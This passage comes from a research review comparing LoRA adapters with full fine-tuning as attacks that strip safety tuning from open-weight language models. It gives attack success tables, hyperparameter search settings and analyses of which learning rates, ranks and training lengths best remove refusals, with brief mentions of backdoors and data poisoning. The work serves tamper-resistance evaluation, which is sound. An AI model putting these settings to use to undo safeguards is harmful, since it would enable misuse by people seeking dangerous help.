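They ran both kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at rank 16 on every linear layer. In the harmfulness results below, the two "unsafe" columns give the percentage of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe, on 400 requests from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. They used only StrongREJECT's questions, not its scoring rubric. The "usefulness" columns give a 70B Llama model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how much the answers would help the person asking.

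| Attack | Learning rate | HarmBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | HarmBench, usefulness | StrongREJECT, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.75 | 5.75 | 4.20 | 1.46 |
| Supervised, full | 0.000001 | 22.75 | 30.03 | 5.42 | 3.65 |
| Supervised, full | 0.00001 | 38.25 | 65.50 | 7.49 | 7.67 |
| Supervised, full | 0.00005 | 44.00 | 68.05 | 6.98 | 7.76 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 0.00001 | 36.50 | 63.58 | 7.20 | 7.50 |
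| Supervised, LoRA | 0.0001 | 41.00 | 66.45 | 7.52 | 7.71 |
| Reinforcement, full | 0.000001 | 45.00 | 78.59 | 9.00 | 9.07 |
| Reinforcement, LoRA | 0.00001 | 45.00 | 77.64 | 9.42 | 9.59 |

The next table shows the percentage of questions the same models still answered correctly on each test. MATH, like GSM8K, is a mathematics test. For WMDP-evil, the researchers rewrote each WMDP question so that the person asking states a malicious purpose, but kept the correct choice the same.

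| Attack | Learning rate | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.40 | 70.40 | 57.24 | 14.96 |
| Supervised, full | 0.000001 | 87.60 | 70.80 | 57.06 | 30.35 |
| Supervised, full | 0.00001 | 33.20 | 61.00 | 49.58 | 52.08 |
| Supervised, full | 0.00005 | 49.40 | 52.60 | 45.77 | 11.80 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 0.00001 | 49.60 | 65.20 | 49.68 | 50.87 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 0.0001 | 35.00 | 37.80 | 41.56 | 49.32 |
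| Reinforcement, full | 0.000001 | 89.20 | 72.40 | 57.10 | 65.34 |
| Reinforcement, LoRA | 0.00001 | 87.80 | 73.20 | 55.88 | 55.02 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning share a learning rate only in the supervised runs at 0.00001. At that rate, Feng and colleagues describe LoRA as learning less and forgetting less than full fine-tuning. The difference in learning was small. LoRA produced 7 fewer unsafe answers out of 400 on HarmBench and 6 fewer out of 313 on StrongREJECT. The difference in forgetting depended on the test. LoRA kept 16 points more on GSM8K and 4 more on MATH, but only 0.1 more on MMLU-Pro.

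The GSM8K scores are also erratic. Full fine-tuning scored higher at a learning rate of 0.00005 than at 0.00001, although the higher rate did more harm to every other ability in the table. Perhaps training on someone else's answers changed how the model writes out its steps, and the score partly reflects that change rather than mathematical ability.

Both runs at a learning rate of 0.00001 lowered MMLU-Pro by about 13% of its starting value, which exceeds TamperBench's 10% limit on utility loss. Of the five supervised runs, only full fine-tuning at 0.000001 stayed within the limit, and it was a fairly weak attack. The researchers didn't report LoRA at a rate below 0.00001, so we can't use these results to measure the gap between supervised LoRA and full fine-tuning within the limit.

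Both reinforcement learning runs stay well within it. Full fine-tuning lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 0.2% and LoRA lowered it by 2.4%. The two attacks produced the same number of unsafe answers on HarmBench and differed by three on StrongREJECT, and the 70B judge rated LoRA's answers as slightly more useful. On WMDP-evil, though, full fine-tuning was 10 points ahead.

Feng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning remains the most effective method for attacks by reinforcement learning. The WMDP-evil result supports this, but it's hard to interpret because the score combines willingness to answer with knowledge. The original model scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it refused most of the questions. LoRA's lower score could mean that the model refused more often or that it reasoned less well. The comparison also covers only one model and one learning rate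 per method. LoRA's rate was ten times as high, and a better rate for LoRA might have eliminated the difference.

Full fine-tuning of the 7B model also took little compute. The supervised attack used 1.5 H200 GPU-hours and the reinforcement learning attack used 1.67. The compute needed for full fine-tuning therefore gives little protection to a model this small, whether or not adapters undo safety training equally well.

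### Why the signs conflict

The table below gives the percentage of answers that counted as harmful in each text-only comparison. The papers use different measures of harm, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between papers. The figures for Feng and colleagues are for the StrongREJECT questions.

| Comparison | LoRA's learning rate as a multiple of full fine-tuning's | Full | LoRA | Full minus LoRA |
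|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 100 harmful examples | 1 | 95.5 | 95.8 | −0.3 |
| Feng and colleagues, supervised | 1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | +1.9 |
| Feng and colleagues, reinforcement | 10 | 78.6 | 77.6 | +1.0 |
| Qi and colleagues, 100 harmful examples | 20 | 80.0 | 80.6 | −0.6 |
| Qi and colleagues, 10 persona examples | 20 | 72.1 | 67.3 | +4.8 |
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca, recommended settings | 5 | 16.1 | 25.2 | −9.1 |
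| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca, equal batch size | 5 | 23.6 | 25.2 | −1.6 |

Some of these signs may mean nothing. Take the supervised comparison on Qwen2.5, with 313 questions and success rates of about 65%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 313) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

The observed difference of 1.9 points is half of that. By the same reasoning, the 4.8-point difference on the persona examples is about 1.3 standard errors. Giving both models the same questions should reduce this noise, but a new training run would add other noise. Only the difference of −9.1 points on Alpaca is clearly too large to be due to chance, and the batch size accounts for most of it.

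The choice of a shared learning rate can favor either method. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a low shared rate tends to make it look like the weaker and gentler attack, while a high one can break the fully fine-tuned model. On WMDP-evil, full fine-tuning at 0.00005 scored 11.8%, while LoRA at twice that rate scored 49.3%. A low rate may not hold LoRA back if training lasts long enough on an easy enough task, which is probably why LoRA tied with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 at a rate that was too low for Llama 3.

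The difference between the two methods also depended on the training data. When the data were harmful or designed to make the model obey, the methods ended up within 5 points of each other. The largest differences, on Alpaca and LLaVA, came from ordinary data not chosen as an attack. Those models were only partly compromised, so small differences in settings could affect the results more. The Alpaca and LLaVA results are useful to a developer who fine-tunes a model for honest purposes and wants to keep its refusals. They are less relevant to an attacker, who can choose the data and change a learning rate that doesn't work. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues imitate this freedom to change settings by searching for good ones with each method.

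## Comparisons that search for each method's best settings

For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings, including learning rate and length of training, for each model and attack. They discarded the runs that reduced the model's general ability too much and kept the most harmful of the rest. Two of their nine attacks were full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same harmful data. Their average StrongREJECT scores were almost equal, at 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

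### How the search worked

The main experiments cover 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen have no added defence. They are Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion) and Mistral-7B, each in a pretrained version and a version its developer trained further. The other five are copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that various researchers trained to resist attacks.

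Both methods used the same 1,350 harmful requests with compliant answers. The table shows which settings could vary.

| Setting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Maximum training steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 | the same |
| Learning rate over time | constant or gradually falling | the same |
| Format of the prompts | three options | the same |
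| Batch size | 16 | 16 |
| Rank r | – | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Scaling constant α | – | 2r |
| Matrices trained | all | an adapter on every attention and MLP matrix |

(The MLP matrices are the other large matrices in each layer, which process each token separately.)

A program called Optuna chose the settings for each run. It begins by sampling widely and then favours settings similar to those that have scored well. After each run, the researchers measured the model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. Once all 40 runs were complete, they reported

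max { Sₜ : Uₜ ≥ 0.9 × U₀ },

where Sₜ is the StrongREJECT score after run t, Uₜ is the MMLU-Pro accuracy after that run, and U₀ is the accuracy of the original model. Qwen3-8B starts at 59%, for example, so only runs that left it with at least 53.1% could count.

The comparison used 40 training runs for each of two methods on each of 21 models, or 1,680 runs in total. The side-by-side studies at fixed settings used a handful of runs each.

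Hossain and colleagues graded the answers twice, once with GPT-4o mini applying the StrongREJECT rubric and once with a smaller model trained to imitate rubric scores. The two sets of scores differ somewhat, so the averages quoted here all come from GPT-4o mini.

### A difference of 0.01

A difference of 0.01 is very small on the StrongREJECT scale. Losing one mark out of five for specificity lowers an answer's score by 0.125, so the two averages would differ by 0.01 if about one answer in twelve lost a single mark. Both averages are rounded, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02.

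The strongest attack overall, a form of jailbreak-tuning that also trains a LoRA adapter, averaged 0.84. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one of the nine attacks.

An average can hide large differences on particular models. Suppose full fine-tuning led by 0.10 on 11 of the models and trailed by 0.09 on the other 10. The average difference would be

(11 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.09) / 21 ≈ 0.0095,

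or about 0.01, although the methods would be far from equal on any single model. LoRA's scores on two of the best-known models are close to its average, at least. It reached 0.81 on Qwen3-8B and 0.83 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In an earlier version of the paper, LoRA's StrongREJECT score was at least as high as full fine-tuning's on 14 of the 21 models, with a comparable or smaller loss of ability. Those attacks used only 64 harmful examples, and the MMLU-Pro test had 140 questions instead of 560. This is weak evidence that LoRA was better, because the 14 include ties, and LoRA would win on 14 or more models about 9% of the time if each method were equally likely to win on any given model. But it does suggest that the order of the two methods isn't stable, since LoRA had a slight advantage in the earlier version and full fine-tuning has one in the later version.

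The choice of models also affects what the averages mean. The five hardened models count towards them, and a lead of only 0.04 for full fine-tuning on each of those five would produce the whole difference:

5 × 0.04 / 21 ≈ 0.0095.

The gap on models without added defences could therefore be zero or slightly negative.

Another eight of the 21 are pretrained models, which have had little or no safety tuning to undo. Attacking them can raise the harmfulness score by teaching them to answer questions. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from several models before and after a LoRA attack. Before the attack, the pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters continued the text of the prompt in nine cases and was incoherent in the other. After the attack, it replied to the request in eight. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from three refusals to none. Only the change in the Instruct model is a loss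 of safety tuning, but the averages include both kinds of change.

That leaves eight ordinary further-trained models, where the question is whether an adapter can undo what the developer did. The rough match across all 21 models makes a large gap on those eight unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. A consistent gap of 0.10 on the eight would have to be offset by an opposite gap of about 0.05 on the other 13.

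### Why the search needs a utility limit

The Optuna search optimized only for a high StrongREJECT score, and the full fine-tuning run with the highest score cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing gives about 10% and could account for most of the remaining accuracy. The model's advantage over guessing fell from 49 points to 8.

The attacked model could still write answers that the grader considered compliant, specific and convincing, but an answer can have all three qualities and be wrong. A model that has lost most of its chemistry knowledge can give detailed, confident instructions that don't work. A search for the most harmful run can therefore favor settings that damage the model, unless the search limits how much damage is allowed.

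Automatic judges can also give misleading scores to broken models, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed in their LoRA experiments. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on several harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. One of the tasks was ARC, a set of school science questions with single-letter answers. The table shows accuracy on ARC and the percentage of answers to harmful requests that the safety classifier Llama Guard labeled unsafe.

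| Model | ARC accuracy, before | ARC accuracy, after | Judged unsafe, before | Judged unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3 | 68.6 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4 | 85.6 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2 | 86.9 | 27.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4 | 91.0 | 6.8 | 35.8 |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard classified a lack of ability as a lack of safety. On these figures, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers five times as often after training on school science, but many of the Qwen models' answers were single letters, which Llama Guard often flagged. It also flagged the answer "FALSE", which a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions gave to a request for help with hiding a murder.

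This supports the general case for checking a model's ability, but TamperBench is less prone to this error. A single-letter answer should get the lowest marks for specificity and convincingness under the StrongREJECT rubric, which would give it a score of 0. An MMLU-Pro limit might not detect such a model, because MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test and these models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions. The rubric should detect a model that can no longer write a coherent answer, while MMLU-Pro should detect one that writes fluently but has lost its knowledge.

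Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend checking the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity is high when text is hard for another language model to predict, for example because it contains a stray letter or a garbled sentence. In their Qwen3-4B runs, the share of answers that the classifier labeled unsafe tended to rise with perplexity.

Hossain and colleagues checked how well MMLU-Pro represents general ability by comparing it with other tests on 48 model-attack pairs. In the 28 pairs where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro scores. The limit is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary competence, but a poor guide to whether an attacked model could still help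 in a laboratory.

It's also a blurry line. With 560 questions and an accuracy of 40%, roughly where Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 560) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

A 10% relative drop from 40% is 4 points, only about twice that. Some runs will pass because the model happened to do well on these questions, and some acceptable runs will fail.

An attacker who wants abusive messages can tolerate a large loss of scientific knowledge, and Hossain and colleagues accept that a successful attack may not always need to preserve the model's ability. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% allowed more harmful runs, particularly on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The 10% limit is suited to testing whether an attacked model could give competent help with something difficult, which is the main reason to worry about open weights.

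### Larger models

Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models with LoRA. Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Both scores are higher than LoRA's results on the 8B models from the same families, even though the attacks on the larger models used 64 examples instead of 1,350.

The researchers didn't run full fine-tuning on either model, but it could have beaten the adapter by at most 0.07 on the 70B model and 0.14 on the 32B model. These limits matter because the expense of full fine-tuning might deter attackers when a model is large, and on the 70B model they would gain very little compliance for the money.

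Larger models can also write better answers, which probably explains part of the increase. The scores are therefore poor evidence that safety tuning is easier to remove from a large model than from a small one.

### Does a tie mean the methods are equivalent?

The search used the same learning-rate range for both methods, from 0.000001 to 0.001, which covers the rates that worked for each in the experiments at fixed settings. But the top of the range is the rate that Qi and colleagues chose for LoRA on Llama 2, and that Hsu and colleagues needed on Llama 3. If a higher rate would have worked better on some models, the search couldn't have found it.

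The maximum rank of 64 and the number of runs may also have held LoRA back. Leaving the learning rate aside, full fine-tuning had 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible combinations of settings, and the choice of rank raised this to 144 for LoRA. Forty runs are enough to try all 36 combinations for full fine-tuning, but at most a little over a quarter of LoRA's 144. TamperBench also gave both methods the same number of runs, although a LoRA run takes less compute.

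All of these restrictions work against LoRA. They can't explain away its near-tie with full fine-tuning, and removing them could only help it.

Other features of the search may have held back full fine-tuning. The most important is that Hossain and colleagues applied the utility limit only after the search was over. During the search, a destructive run with a high StrongREJECT score therefore counted as a success and led Optuna to try more runs with similar settings. The Qwen3-8B result shows that full fine-tuning can score highest with such destructive settings, so the search may have used many of its runs on models that the researchers later had to discard.

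The number of surviving runs matters because the highest of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores. Suppose that 20 LoRA runs and 10 full fine-tuning runs survive, all equally good on average, and that chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 10 about 1.54. This gives LoRA an advantage of

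(1.87 − 1.54) × 0.02 ≈ 0.007,

which is close to the size of the reported difference. These survival numbers are invented, but a bias of this kind wouldn't disappear when averaged over 21 models. Including the utility limit in the search itself would reduce the problem, since Optuna would then have a reason to avoid destructive settings.

Hossain and colleagues fixed the optimizer for both methods. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added two other optimizers to the LoRA search and ran 70 trials, but found no stronger attack. A larger dataset did make the attack stronger, so the tie between the two methods at 1,350 examples may not hold for an attacker with much more data.

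The score may also be too close to its maximum to separate the methods. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B still refused 10% of requests and scored 0.84. Because refusals score 0, the answers it did give must have averaged

0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93

for specificity and convincingness combined. Attacks that make a model comply nine times out of ten, with answers that already get nearly full marks, have little room to differ. The 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct shows that higher overall scores are possible, though, so the ceiling probably narrows the gap without fully hiding it.

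A related weakness is that StrongREJECT mostly measures compliance. The pretrained Qwen3-0.6B has about a thirteenth as many parameters as the 8B version and stores far less knowledge, yet it averaged 0.76 across the same malicious attacks, only 0.08 below the 8B version. If the score differs so little between those two models, it would barely change with a modest difference in expertise between two attacked copies of the same model. This could matter for the two reinforcement learning attacks by Feng and colleagues, which scored almost the same on the StrongREJECT questions but 10 points apart on WMDP-evil.

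Comparing the best final results also leaves out how quickly each attack works. Most evaluations test a model only before and after fine-tuning, but *TamperTest* describes a framework that tracks safety and general ability throughout. This tracking could show whether one method removes refusals sooner or passes through a stage where the model is compliant and still fully capable. Speed matters more to someone renting GPUs by the hour than to someone with unlimited time. For the person renting, LoRA's cheaper steps might make up for needing more of them.

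Given these results, a careful LoRA search is a good substitute for full fine-tuning when a developer wants to know whether a model's refusals would survive fine-tuning. The search needs to be careful because TamperBench's averages come from the best of up to 40 runs per model. A tester who runs LoRA once, with settings borrowed from another model, has much less reason to expect the same result.

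## How rank, learning rate, data and training length change the result

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues varied the learning rate, rank and training length together and reported the best run. Their results show that good settings for LoRA exist, but not which settings matter most. Finding that out requires changing one setting at a time, which few researchers have done while removing safety tuning. Fewer still have also run full fine-tuning for comparison. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from ordinary training on code, mathematics or chat. That evidence is indirect, since teaching a model to program is probably a much larger change than getting it to stop refusing.

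### Learning rate

The same learning rate produces different steps in the two methods. Take a matrix W with d rows and k columns, and let G be the gradient, a matrix of the same shape that gives the effect of each weight on the training loss. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, full fine-tuning first changes W by

−ηG.

LoRA instead trains B and A in the sum W + sBA, where s = α/r. By the chain rule, the gradient is sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero and A doesn't move. B moves from zero to −ηsGAᵀ. The first change to the model is therefore

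s × (−ηsGAᵀ) × A = −ηs²GAᵀA.

This differs from the full fine-tuning step in both direction and size. The direction changes because AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along the r random directions in A. For the size, suppose that A's entries start as random numbers spread evenly between −1/√k and 1/√k. On average, AᵀA is then r/(3k) times the identity matrix, and the LoRA step is s²r/(3k) times the full one. With k = 4096, r = 16 and α = 32, s is 2 and the factor is

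4 × 16 / 12,288 ≈ 0.005, or about 1/190.

The difference shrinks as training goes on, because B grows and A starts to move too.

Most of these experiments use the Adam optimizer or a close variant, which changes the calculation. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the first step moves every trained parameter by about η, however small its gradient. In full fine-tuning, this step moves every weight in W by about η. In LoRA, it moves every entry of B by about η, which changes the model by roughly −ηs × sign(GAᵀ)A, where "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. The factor s now appears once instead of twice, but LoRA's step still differs from full fine-tuning's.

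LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines. The researchers tried a range of rates for each method on 14 Llama and Qwen models, using an ordinary instruction dataset, and fitted a ratio of 9.8. They say they have no adequate theory for this number. The measured ratio stayed near 10 whatever the model's width, whereas a simple analysis predicts the width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a model of width 4096 with α = 32.

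*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) also found that LoRA's best learning rates were ten times those for full fine-tuning when training Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. LoRA's best rates were often between 0.00005 and 0.0005. This suggests that TamperBench's search range was fair to both methods, since it extends well beyond the good rates for each. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which makes the comparison less fair.

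*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides the clearest direct evidence that this matters for safety. The paper is about a defence, but for comparison it also reports attacks on a model with ordinary safety tuning. The standard attack was full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three tests.

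| Method | Learning rate | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 51.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00001 | 1.3 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.00001 | 8.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00005 | 67.5 |

If the LoRA runs used the same data and number of steps as the standard attack, the gap was about +50 points when both used the same learning rate and −16 when LoRA's rate was five times as high. Even if they didn't, the two rank-32 rows show that a rank-32 adapter could remove the safety tuning and that the lower rate had limited how much it removed. Someone who tried only the lower rate could easily have concluded that LoRA can't remove safety tuning.

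Hsu and colleagues found a tie on Llama 2 even though they also gave both methods the same learning rate. However, their rate was 0.00005, at the bottom of the range that worked for LoRA in the code and mathematics experiments.

Hsu and colleagues also found that, when training on the harmless Alpaca data, a higher learning rate removed more safety tuning but considerably damaged the model's usefulness. Feng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their supervised LoRA attacks. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) provides indirect support, reporting that LoRA usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning does, but can destroy more of them at large learning rates. An attacker who wants to stay within a utility limit therefore has to find a rate high enough to remove safety tuning but low enough to keep the model useful.

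It isn't clear how hard it is to find a good learning rate for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning when they trained on written answers. But Thinking Machines found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA did well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

### Rank

A low rank could limit an attack by giving the adapter too few parameters to store what it has to learn. Thinking Machines suggest a rough way to check this. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token.

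Hsu and colleagues matched full fine-tuning with a small adapter of about 4.2 million parameters, enough to store 8.4 million bits. If each of their 100 harmful examples was 300 tokens long, the whole dataset contained about 30,000 bits, roughly 1/280 of the adapter's capacity. An attack also doesn't need to memorise its training data. On this estimate, a fine-tuning attack on a few hundred examples needs far less capacity than an adapter has, even at rank 1.

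Few published tests vary the rank while removing safety tuning. The most direct compares rank 32 with rank 128 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The higher rank raised the attack success rate from 1.3% to 8.9%, but a fivefold increase in the learning rate raised it far more. TamperBench's published results are for the best combination of settings, so they don't show the effect of rank alone.

Part of the apparent effect of rank may be an effect of step size. BA is a sum of r terms, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. At the first step, every term has the same expected value. With α fixed, the factor α/r turns the sum into an average, so the expected change doesn't depend on the rank. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and saw almost identical learning curves early in training at different ranks. Many researchers instead set α = 2r, which fixes α/r at 2. The expected first change then grows in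 proportion to r, so moving from rank 8 to rank 64 multiplies it by eight. Hossain and colleagues used this rule, so their search over ranks was partly a second search over step sizes.

Some related results also bear on rank:

- *SaLoRA* (2025) describes training simple classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts and safe responses from the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-Chat. After LoRA training at several ranks, their accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer tested. The low ranks therefore didn't leave the model's safety-related activity intact, although the test didn't measure how often the model gave harmful answers.
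- *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) covers the reverse task, adding safety with LoRA. Rank had only a slight effect, and very large ranks weakened the improvement.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) is about poisoned training data that passes an unwanted behaviour on to a model. The effect stayed level or fell as rank rose. Full fine-tuning had only a weak effect at every learning rate tried, and even at its best rate it transferred less of the behaviour than LoRA did at any rank's best rate.
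- *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports tests at ranks from 4 to 512. Low ranks were more vulnerable to poisoned data meant to make the model perform badly in general, while high ranks were more vulnerable to backdoors, which are hidden triggers for a chosen behaviour.

These experiments show that giving an attack more trainable parameters doesn't always make it more effective, but none of them measured how well a fine-tuning attack removes refusals. Some rank-one edits remove refusals, which suggests that the change an attacker needs can be very simple.

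#### Indirect evidence from ordinary training

Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. They searched for a good learning rate at each rank and measured the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the training answers. High-rank adapters learned about as well as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then learned more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks.

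Reinforcement learning needed even less capacity: rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The company attributes this to how little information the training signal contains. A single reward at the end of an answer supplies about 1 bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

Biderman and colleagues gave LoRA a harder test by training Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, and separately on question-answer pairs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, or on GSM8K. The figures for full fine-tuning and rank 256 are the best scores reached during training, while those for rank 64 were measured after four passes through the data.

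| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | HumanEval | – | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Raw mathematical text | GSM8K | – | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code questions and answers | HumanEval | 41.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | GSM8K | 62.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |

When trained on raw text, LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning, even at rank 256. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code did about as well (21.8%) as rank-256 LoRA on 20 billion. When trained on questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning, but lower ranks fell short on code, with rank 16 reaching only 35.8% after four passes through the data.

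The estimate based on bits fits the raw-text results. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, enough to store 1.3 billion bits, while the training text contained 20 billion tokens. The estimate fits the code results less well. The code questions contained 73 million tokens and a rank-64 adapter can store about 320 million bits, yet it solved 8 percentage points fewer problems than full fine-tuning. So an adapter can evidently have enough capacity by this estimate and still learn a difficult skill poorly. This error probably doesn't matter for a small harmful dataset, which leaves a much larger margin, but it would matter to an attacker trying to teach a model a whole field.

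The two studies also disagree about α. Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256, α = 512 worked much better than α = 32 at every learning rate they tried, and they call the rule α = 2r crucial for high ranks. Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with α = 32 and couldn't find a better value. The difference in datasets may explain the disagreement. Raising α isn't quite the same as raising the learning rate, because a higher learning rate also makes A change faster.

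Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at a range of ranks on question answering and reasoning. LoRA was competitive and sometimes better, particularly on reasoning tasks at specific ranks. This again suggests that the highest rank isn't always the best choice.

Rank also affects how much the attack damages the model. Biderman and colleagues found that after training on code questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the rank-64 model averaged 50.9%. After training on mathematics questions and answers, full fine-tuning and rank 256 differed by less than one point. If a fine-tuning attack behaves like the code training, a low-rank adapter could train for longer before it breaks a utility limit, which would help LoRA in a comparison like TamperBench's.

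### Amount and type of data

Full fine-tuning should eventually have an advantage as the attack uses more data, because the adapter will run out of capacity. By the same estimate as before, a rank-8 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 24 million parameters and can store 48 million bits, enough for about 160,000 examples of 300 tokens each.

Hossain and colleagues tested a much smaller increase in data. They ran 70 LoRA attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples and another 70 with 3,000. The best StrongREJECT score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70, with a similar loss of general ability. They tested only one model, and some of the difference could be chance. They also didn't repeat the test with full fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the gap between the methods widened or narrowed.

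The share of harmful examples in the training data also matters. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), an early version of TamperBench, LoRA's attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 13% with harmless data to over 62% at the highest level of contamination, while the model's MMLU score stayed at about 46%. This experiment also had no full fine-tuning run, so it shows how strong LoRA attacks can be but not how they compare with full fine-tuning.

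Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakens a model's refusals as a side effect. LoRA tends to disturb a model's earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning does, so it might also preserve more of the safety tuning. *SPQR* (2025) supports this for models that generate images. Harmless training with LoRA generally damaged their safeguards less than broader training did, and the damage was greater at rank 16 than at rank 4. However, in the LLaVA experiments of Zong and colleagues, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning, at least until they removed the harmful samples.

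The content of the data probably matters more than the number of examples. Long attacks on models with filtered training data have to teach facts missing from pretraining. This is harder than removing refusals and looks more like the raw-text experiments of Biderman and colleagues, where LoRA fell clearly behind full fine-tuning.

### Training length

LoRA learns slowly at first because its B matrix starts at zero, and its steps become more effective as B grows. Thinking Machines therefore expect the best learning rate to be higher in short runs. Their preliminary evidence suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under roughly 100 steps, falling to 10 times for longer ones. Many attacks are this short; *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports that an adapter undid the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b in as few as 70 steps.

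*HarmRLVR* (2025), which compares supervised attacks with reinforcement learning, reports the largest lead for full fine-tuning over LoRA in a long attack. Its LoRA runs used rank 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Attack | Passes through the data | Attack success rate (%) | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, full | 25 | 85.05 | 4.81 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 200 | 64.26 | 4.45 |
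| Reinforcement, full | 100 | 96.01 | 4.94 |
| Reinforcement, LoRA | 500 | 95.07 | 4.85 |

In the supervised attacks, LoRA trained for eight times as many passes through the data as full fine-tuning and still finished 21 points behind. With reinforcement learning, it needed five times as many passes and came within a point. The supervised gap is weak evidence that full fine-tuning removes safety tuning more thoroughly than a well-tuned adapter, because LoRA's learning rate was only a fifth of the lowest rate that usually suited it in the code and mathematics experiments. The rank-32 attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B failed at the same rate. A higher rate might have closed much of the gap in far fewer passes. The supervised result does show that extra training doesn't reliably make up for a low learning rate.

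Longer training can strengthen an attack even on a model with an added defence. *Antibody* (2026) reports that a defence called Booster became significantly less effective as the number of passes rose from 10 to 100. This experiment compared two defences, not LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Extra steps also cost money, although each LoRA step takes less arithmetic. For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications and additions per token, while LoRA needs 2N² + 6Nr, because it never computes the gradient of the frozen matrix. With N = 4096 and r = 64, LoRA needs

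(2 + 6 × 64/4096) / 3 ≈ 0.70

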